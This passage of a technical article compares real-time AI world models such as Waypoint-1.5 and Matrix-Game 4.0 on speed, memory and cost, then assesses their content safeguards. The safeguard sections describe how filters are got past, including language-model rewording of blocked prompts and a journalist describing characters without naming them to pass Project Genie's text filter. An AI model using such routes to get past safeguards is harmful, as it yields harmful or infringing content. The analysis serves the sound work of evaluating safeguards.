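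A player would also notice the delay between pressing a key and seeing the first picture that reflects it. Zhang and colleagues measured this delay at 112 milliseconds for Matrix-Game 4.0, while Overworld has published no such measurement. However, the 112 milliseconds and the 83 frames a second both come from a version with one denoising step, while the example videos come from a version with two, which runs at 57 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues publish no score comparing the picture quality of the two versions.

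Matrix-Game 4.0 needs a separate network for each game, and someone has to build the crude world first. Waypoint-1.5 starts from almost any picture and runs on graphics cards as old as the RTX 3060, though slowly. Matrix-Game 4.0 is the stronger open system for a shooter with consistent rules, but Waypoint-1.5 still had no clear open rival in December for walking around inside a photograph, such as one of a forest path, at a game's frame rate.

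Overworld doesn't appear to have replaced Waypoint-1.5. In May 2026, its Hugging Face collections held only Waypoint-1 and Waypoint-1.5. In October, Hu and colleagues still used Waypoint-1.5 to represent the company in a test of the latest systems. Overworld may have released a successor in the last weeks of the year, but there is no sign of one.

### A sliding window or a stored place

Waypoint-1.5 loses the green door after eight and a half seconds because its window slides past the last frame that showed it. The obvious remedy is a longer window, but that quickly fills a gaming card. At 720p, the stored keys and values of one latent frame take about 50 megabytes across all 24 layers. A full minute of them, roughly the span Genie 3 can draw on, would take

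50.3 MB × 15 × 60 ≈ 45 GB

and an RTX 5090 has 32. Keeping every eighth frame in only six layers, as Waypoint-1.5 does for its long-range memory, would bring a minute down to about 1.4 gigabytes. Those six layers would then have seven times as many past frames to search, and Overworld would have to train on much longer clips.

World Labs says an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames a second would need more than 100,000 tokens a second with ordinary video methods, and keeping an hour of it in memory would mean attending to well over 100 million tokens.

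Other systems avoid the problem by storing past frames with the camera's position. When the player turns back towards the door, the program looks for old frames whose view overlaps the one it is about to generate and gives the network only those. This works the same whether the door was last in view twenty seconds or ten minutes ago. HY-WorldPlay works roughly like this.

WorldCrafter adds two refinements. Yu and colleagues choose the old frames as a set that covers as much of the coming view as possible. Otherwise, a program might pick five nearly identical pictures of the door and none of the wall beside it. A second network, already trained to recreate scenes from new angles, then condenses the chosen frames into a fixed number of tokens for the coming camera position. This keeps the work for each new piece of video from growing with the archive of frames.

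Storing frames doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well. Yu and colleagues tested how closely a model's view of a place on a return visit matched its first view. Echo-WM, which has a plain sliding window, scored 12.6 decibels. HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3.5, which have more elaborate memories, both scored 13.0, far below the 20.9 of WorldCrafter's faster version. HY-WorldPlay also did somewhat better than Echo-WM on the other three measures of similarity, and Matrix-Game 3.5 did so on two of them. Yu and colleagues built both WorldCrafter and the test, so an independent repeat would be useful. WorldCrafter needs a four-GPU machine to reach 16 frames a second.

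Overworld couldn't simply add such a memory to Waypoint-1.5, because the method needs the camera's position. WorldCrafter receives the exact camera path, but Waypoint-1.5 receives only key presses and mouse movements, which don't reliably show how far the view has moved or turned. A program would have to estimate the camera's position from the generated images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in such estimates can build up until the scene collapses.

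Their own solution is to keep memory in a game engine's data instead of the video network. If the data has a green door at the end of the corridor, the crude frame shows it there after any length of time, open or shut as the player left it. The design also covers Matiana's door with no room behind it. An AI agent that writes code would invent the room, such as a storeroom with a locked chest, and add it to the engine's data, so the same chest would be there on the next visit. The network can still change details such as the grain of the wood between visits, so it also receives up to three saved frames from earlier views of the place. The design requires a game engine, which Overworld set out to do without.

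### Adapting a video model or training a small one

Most of these developers start from a large video-generation model that someone else trained. Rajpal and colleagues instead built Waypoint-1.5 from scratch for gaming graphics cards, although they borrowed its autoencoder.

Adapting an existing model needs much less data. Zhang and colleagues started with the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba, and recorded 1,712 hours of paired crude and detailed footage. That is less than 2% of what Overworld used, though it covers only four settings. They first trained the network to follow the crude frames, which took 4,000 training steps on 64 processors. They then made it generate latent frames one at a time, in order, and finally distilled it to one or two denoising steps.

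The adapted network also keeps abilities it wouldn't learn from gameplay recordings with control logs. Runway built GWM Worlds 2 on a model that already produced video and audio from text, so it can act on a typed command and generate speech, while Waypoint-1.5 can do neither.

The disadvantage of adapting an existing model is that its design may not suit live play. DreamForge-World is a good example because it descends from a Wan2.1 model with 1.3 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Waypoint-1.5. On an RTX 4090, it reaches about a fifth of Waypoint-1.5's frame rate, with a smaller picture. One likely reason is that Wan2.1's autoencoder shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, compared with sixteenfold for Waypoint-1.5, so the network has to process four times as many tokens for the same picture. The software also matters, and comparing two systems can't show how much each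 factor contributes.

Matrix-Game 4.0 suggests that the handicap comes from the particular model inherited and not from adaptation itself. Its newer base compresses video as tightly as Waypoint-1.5 does, with one token for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels. It also makes only two network passes per latent frame, one to remove the noise and one to fill the cache, where Waypoint-1.5 makes five. Multiplying parameters, tokens and passes gives the approximate number of multiplications for each latent frame:

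Matrix-Game 4.0: 5 billion × 405 × 2 ≈ 4.1 trillion

Waypoint-1.5: 1.28 billion × 512 × 5 ≈ 3.3 trillion

A network four times as large therefore needs only about a quarter more computation to run, not counting the comparisons between tokens. The crude frames probably make this possible, since a network that starts with the scene's layout needs fewer steps to fill in the rest.

lucidml took Overworld's route with far fewer resources. abhisheksensharma started from the project's own image generator, added parts that connect one frame to the next, and trained on video and gameplay. A single developer can evidently get a playable result this way, but without a frame rate nobody can tell whether the smaller network is also faster.

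### One latent frame or a whole chunk at a time

A program can generate latent frames one at a time or several together as a chunk. *ABot-World-0* describes the trade-off. Generating frame by frame lets a key press affect the next picture, but the network has to run all its denoising steps for every frame. Generating a chunk spreads those steps over many pictures, which raises the frame rate and makes neighbouring pictures more consistent, but the player can't influence a chunk once it has started.

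AgentGarten, which runs on one H100, has a high frame rate but a long delay. It generates a chunk of 16 frames in 439 milliseconds, or about 36 frames a second, which is faster than Genie 3. But a key press that arrives just after a chunk has begun must wait 878 milliseconds, for that chunk and the next to finish. Zhang and colleagues use this two-chunk rule to estimate the delay of most rival systems in their comparison, but they measured the delay of their own. The rule looks fair, because it would give Matrix-Game 4.0 a delay of 96 milliseconds, close to the 112 they measured. However, the rivals other than AgentGarten make larger pictures, which probably accounts for part of their longer delays.

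Like Waypoint-1.5, Matrix-Game 4.0 generates one latent frame of four pictures at a time. Even so, a small shortfall in speed can cause a long delay. One of Zhang and colleagues' software changes raised the frame rate only from 58 to 66 frames a second but cut the delay from 367 to 121 milliseconds. The game ran at 60 frames a second, so the slower version was probably falling behind the engine and building up a queue. If so, the two-step version, at 57 frames a second, may have a delay well over 112 milliseconds.

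### Running locally or in the cloud

Cost favours whoever already owns the hardware. Suppose an RTX 5090 costs $2,000, the computer draws 0.6 kilowatts during play, and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. An hour of play then uses 12 cents of electricity. If a data-centre chip costs $3 an hour to rent and serves one player at a time, the card pays for itself after about 700 hours:

2,000 / (3 − 0.12) ≈ 694

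At two hours a week, that takes more than six years, though all these prices are assumptions. Someone who bought the card for ordinary games pays only for the electricity, while someone who wants to try a generated world for an evening is better off renting. Cloud costs also grow with every hour each player spends, which may be one reason Google limits Project Genie to a minute at a time.

Network delay is a limited argument for local play, because generating frames can take much longer than sending them. Magpie, another system that runs on an H100, takes about 1.55 seconds to respond. Encoding and sending the pictures takes only about 0.1 seconds of that, and preparing and generating a chunk of 20 frames takes the rest. A tenth of a second matters more for a fast model, and would more than double the estimated 74 milliseconds that Waypoint-1.5 takes on an RTX 5090. But the total of about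 174 milliseconds would still be less than half the estimated delay on an RTX 3060 at home, so the owner of an old card would probably get a quicker response from a good server.

Privacy and control are clearer advantages. A seed image might show the inside of the player's home, and a cloud service has to receive that image. Biome generates the world entirely on the player's own graphics card, so the image needn't leave the computer. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer closes the service, changes the price or limits access to one country. Programmers can modify it too.

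A cloud server with 80 gigabytes of memory or more could hold the minute of full context that doesn't fit on an RTX 5090, and players can reach it through a browser on a Mac or a thin laptop. Server chips can also run larger networks, but these don't consistently give the player better results. Project Genie was no more accurate than Waypoint-1.5 at matching the size and direction of movement in the two scenes where Hu and colleagues tested both. Its total error was 55% and 44% of the true movement, compared with 50% and 51% for Waypoint-1.5. In *WorldRoamBench*, which didn't include Waypoint-1.5, Genie 3 had the best overall first-person score, 70.3 out of 100, with Lyra 2.0 less than a point behind. On visual quality alone, Genie 3 scored eight points lower than a version of the 2.6-billion-parameter SANA-WM.

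World Labs expects its cloud models to become fast and cheap as hardware and software improve. Better software helps gaming cards too. Zhang and colleagues raised the frame rate on an RTX 5090 from 4.5 to 83 frames a second. Cutting the denoising steps from four to one roughly doubled the speed, and most of the remaining ninefold gain came from a smaller picture decoder, 8-bit weights and code written specially for the card.

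## Content safeguards on the hosted and the downloaded versions

When Waypoint-1.5 runs on a player's own computer, nobody else sees the pictures, and most of the checks on Overworld.stream don't apply. Overworld's model cards refer readers to a company post, "Engineering Safety for Interactive World Models", but it doesn't appear in web searches. The technical report therefore has the fullest public account of the safeguards.

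### Why a live world is hard to moderate

An image service can check a picture before showing it, and a video site can check a whole clip before publishing it. Waypoint-1.5 shows frames as it generates them, and what comes next depends on the player. Suppose the seed image shows a harmless forest path, and the player follows it to a cottage. When the player opens the door, the model has to generate the room behind it and could include a body on the floor, which a filter that checked only the seed image would not catch.

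A prompt doesn't limit the scene for long either. In avaer's Hacker News thread, roskelld described a fantasy scene in the first Waypoint that ended up as an abstract science-fiction space.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how many harmful frames a viewer would see before each kind of check stopped the stream. It tested a video generator that is close to Waypoint-1.5 in size and also uses Self-Forcing and four denoising steps, but takes text prompts instead of key presses. Each stream had 81 frames, or about five seconds of video.

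| Check | Harmful frames shown per unsafe stream | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Image checker, 2 frames a second | 12.1 | 11.0 | 0.9% |
| Image checker, 16 frames a second | 9.4 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.9 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on suspicious chunks only | 2.4 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

The image checker did poorly even when it checked nearly every frame, partly because harm can depend on the order of events. A still of someone stepping over a railing looks ordinary even if the full sequence is harmful. The method in the last row uses a small detector to check the generator's internal numbers before the images are produced, and runs the video model only when something looks suspicious.

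Cao and colleagues also tried 130 plainly harmless prompts on risky subjects, and their automatic labelling marked 24% of the resulting streams as harmful. It marked 3% for ordinary prompts, which is roughly its false alarm rate.

Cao and colleagues also changed the prompt partway through some streams, which of all their tests most resembles a player steering. After a switch to an unsafe prompt, viewers saw an average of 10.9 harmful frames with no check. Using the small detector and the video model together reduced this only to 6.6, while running the video model on every chunk reduced it to 1.5. They explain that the key-value cache still holds the harmless opening, so the pictures change before the model's internal values do. Waypoint-1.5 uses the same kind of cache, so a similar detector might also react late.

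Checking everything with the video model would be hard at Waypoint-1.5's speed. The video model took 322 milliseconds per chunk, but a chunk is usually 12 frames, which last 200 milliseconds at 60 frames a second, so a single copy of the model would fall behind. Several copies could share the work, but holding each chunk until its check finished would still add about a third of a second to every response. The small detector takes only 1.8 milliseconds.

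False alarms also add up in a long session. If each five-second stretch had an independent 1.8% chance of a wrongful stop, the chance of at least one in ten minutes would be

1 − 0.982¹²⁰ ≈ 0.89

Neighbouring stretches resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower. But an error rate that looks small for a short clip can be a serious nuisance in a game.

### Scanning the training footage

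Overworld's first safeguard is to exclude footage from sources known for adult content or personal information. Rajpal and colleagues then scan the remaining footage with two classifiers in sequence. One is an explicit-content detector based on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The other uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, with phrases chosen to find possible depictions of minors in realistic, cartoon and other styles.

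The program records which frames it flagged and whether to exclude the clip. People then review material flagged above a confidence threshold. Because the records are permanent, Overworld can apply stricter criteria later without scanning everything again.

The choice of threshold matters because there is so much footage. At 60 frames a second, 100,000 hours contain 21.6 billion frames. If the program checked all of them and wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 10,000, reviewers would have to look at about 2.2 million false alarms, which would take 600 hours at one second each. A higher threshold reduces that work but lets more unsafe frames through. Rajpal and colleagues don't give the threshold, the number of frames checked per second, or the share of unsafe frames the classifiers miss.

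Small figures are a likely weak point. Normally, the version of CLIP that Overworld uses shrinks a picture to 224 pixels high and processes it in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A distant character 60 pixels tall in a 720p frame would shrink to about 19 pixels, less than the height of one patch.

The scan also covers only sexual content and minors. Rajpal and colleagues mention no filter for violence, and such a filter would be hard to combine with a dataset of popular games. The network has therefore probably learned from plenty of shooting and fighting.

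### Rewriting the prompt

On the hosted service, a visitor can type a description of a world, and a program called the sanitiser rewrites it. The sanitiser replaces sexual content, minors, celebrities, recognisable brands and characters, and some other categories with a safe description of a place. For example, it might change a request for a famous wizard's school to a candlelit stone castle.

Overworld's software then turns the description into a seed image and a short synthetic video that continues from it, and uses an inverse dynamics model to produce key presses and mouse movements that fit the video. The world model therefore starts from a short video with matching controls, as in its training data, instead of a single still image.

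Other developers refuse unsafe prompts instead of rewriting them. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which describes a real-time video editor, recommends rejecting requests that clearly break the rules. Rewriting is friendlier to someone who mentions a film character in passing, and it gives people probing the filter less information about what triggered it. Overworld's sanitiser used to report what it had removed but now returns only the new text, so an ordinary user may not learn why the generated world doesn't match their prompt.

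Text filters have trouble with requests that describe something without naming it. Cao and colleagues had a language model reword 366 prompts that their filter had blocked, with up to eight attempts each. The filter accepted reworded versions of 154, and the resulting streams averaged 14.9 harmful frames. Overworld's sanitiser might do better because it rewrites descriptions instead of only accepting or rejecting them, but the company has published no results.

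The best outside evidence on safeguards in a comparable service comes from Google's Project Genie. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) reports that Project Genie refused when the journalist Jay Peters asked for a world based on the game Kingdom Hearts. When he described the characters without naming them, the text filter let the request through and Project Genie produced a preview picture with close copies of Donald Duck and Goofy, but a later check blocked the playable world.

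Peters had more success generating worlds based on Nintendo's games, including one with the hero of Zelda. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reports that requests for Mario worlds later produced a warning. Google could change the rules for everyone at once because Project Genie runs on its servers. This evidence comes from a journalist's trials and users' clips, not a systematic test, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards work.

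Pictures need checking as well as text, because a starting picture and a text that each look harmless can produce a harmful video together. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests video generators with such pairs. Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, lists precautions for uploaded photos of people. Rajpal and colleagues describe a text filter but no check on user-supplied pictures.

### Checks during and after generation

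In the technical report's two-sentence section "Mid-Generation Classification & Redirection", Rajpal and colleagues explain that a safe prompt can still lead to an unsafe scene as the player moves around. They don't name a classifier or say how often one would run or how the program would redirect a scene. Overworld may have such a system, but the report gives no evidence of one.

The section on output is slightly more specific. On Overworld.stream, classifiers check generated content before it reaches the user. But Rajpal and colleagues describe this as an analysis of "completed outputs", and a live session isn't complete until the player stops. They could mean completed frames, short groups of frames, or recordings, though checking a recording would be too late to protect the person who had just played the session.

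They also leave out what the classifiers look for, what happens when one finds a problem, and how much delay the check adds. They give no error rates for these classifiers or for any other safeguard. Cao and colleagues show that such figures can be collected. They had 50 people judge 790 chunks of video without seeing the automatic labels. When borderline cases counted as harmful, 96% of the chunks that their labelling program flagged were harmful, and the program found 83% of all harmful chunks.

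### Testing, monitoring and terms of service

Before each major release, Overworld's staff try to make the model produce forbidden content through reworded prompts, long sequences of actions and unusual inputs. The company then does a controlled release on Overworld.stream and watches how people try to get around the safeguards. Rajpal and colleagues say that attempts seen on the service influenced Waypoint-1.5, but give no examples or counts.

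The heading of this part of the report includes the words "Independent Audit", but the text covers only feedback from researchers, artists and community members, and public channels for reporting problems. In mid-2026 Overworld was still building dashboards to show what people request and how often the classifiers flag something.

Nobody outside the company appears to have tested Waypoint-1.5's safeguards. Research on world-model safety often concerns a different problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) covers 163 works and focuses on how a model's wrong predictions can cause an AI system that plans with it to make unsafe decisions.

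Research on games is closer to Overworld's situation. Age ratings assume someone can inspect a game before it goes on sale, and *AI Native Games* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when content is generated during play. It recommends combining classifiers, player reports, age filters and incident logs, since none is enough alone.

The last safeguard is Overworld's terms of service, which ban certain kinds of content on Overworld.stream, in Biome and on partner services that host the models. Overworld can close the account of someone who breaks the terms on its own servers, but it has no obvious way to notice a breach in Biome, which can work offline.

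### What remains at home

Overworld warns on its model card that the hosted safeguards "may not transfer fully to raw checkpoint use", meaning use of the downloaded weights. This is an understatement for anyone who runs the card's sample code, which loads a picture and starts generating with no filter in between.

| Safeguard | Overworld.stream | Biome | Weights in another program |
|---|---|---|---|
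| Filtered training footage | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the network |
| Prompt rewriting | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Output classifiers | Yes | None described | No |
| Monitoring by Overworld | In development | None described | No |
| Terms of service | Yes | Yes | Only for Overworld's partners |

Biome's test versions can turn text into a scene, but Rajpal and colleagues don't say whether the same sanitiser checks that text. Overworld mentions no content filter on Biome's GitHub page. Biome's source code is public, so a programmer could remove a filter if there is one.

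The filtered training footage is therefore the only technical safeguard that clearly comes with the weights. It should make the network worse at inventing explicit scenes, since it was trained on few or none. It gives less protection when the player supplies an explicit picture or a photograph of a real person, because Overworld's models continue an existing scene more easily than they invent one. The models render faces and people badly, which limits the harm for now.

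The model card also lists uses that Overworld doesn't intend, including illegal content, sexual content involving minors or people who haven't consented, impersonation, harassment, infringing copies of characters or celebrities, surveillance, and safety-critical decisions. The list also covers any service that removes reasonable safeguards while serving the public "at scale".

This list has little legal force of its own, because the Apache 2.0 licence on the weights contains no list of forbidden uses. Some other developers' licences do, including the one used for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Such a licence would give Overworld grounds to act against a company that built an abusive service on Waypoint-1.5, although it would do little to stop an anonymous person at home. The licence on these weights mostly grants permission, though Rajpal and colleagues call licensing a safety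 mechanism. A company that wants to host the model responsibly has to build its own filters, because Overworld doesn't list the sanitiser and classifiers among the parts it has released.

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let outsiders study a system and research safeguards for it without the developer's permission. The small detector that Cao and colleagues built reads numbers from inside the generator, which a researcher can't get from a website that only sends pictures. Anyone with the weights and a suitable graphics card could build a similar detector for Waypoint-1.5.

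The privacy and control that players gain from running the model locally also matter, because Overworld's monitoring for misuse involves recording what people ask for. A horror writer or a game studio may need scenes that a general-purpose filter would block, and running the model locally lets them decide for themselves what to allow.

The case against offering a download without filters is that the people most likely to misuse the model are also the most likely to choose that version. They can train it further on the material Overworld removed. That needn't take 100,000 hours of footage, since Overworld staff trained their Tekken model, of about the same size, on roughly seven hours. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, Overworld can fix its website but can't recall downloaded copies. The 360p version alone had 1,549 downloads in a month, according to Overworld's model card from late June.

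Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe either. *VMDT* (2025) tested four open video generators and one closed one with harmful prompts. Luma, the closed commercial model, was the safest, but none of the five was robust enough. Some models failed to produce harmful videos only because they couldn't follow complicated prompts, and that protection disappears as models improve.

The risk this release adds depends on what else people can download. Open video generators such as Wan already make clips from text, while Waypoint-1.5 takes no text, draws people poorly and drifts, so it is a poor choice for faking a video of a real person. The benefits to researchers and players therefore seem to outweigh the added risk. That could change with a successor that keeps a face stable for minutes, which would make the same licence harder to defend.

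Home users who want a filter, such as parents, currently have to find or build one. Overworld could offer a local classifier in Biome, on by default, that adults can turn off. If it were as fast as the detector Cao and colleagues built, it would use less than 3% of the 67 milliseconds available for each latent frame. The classifier would not stop a determined programmer, but it would protect people who never meant to turn the safeguards off.
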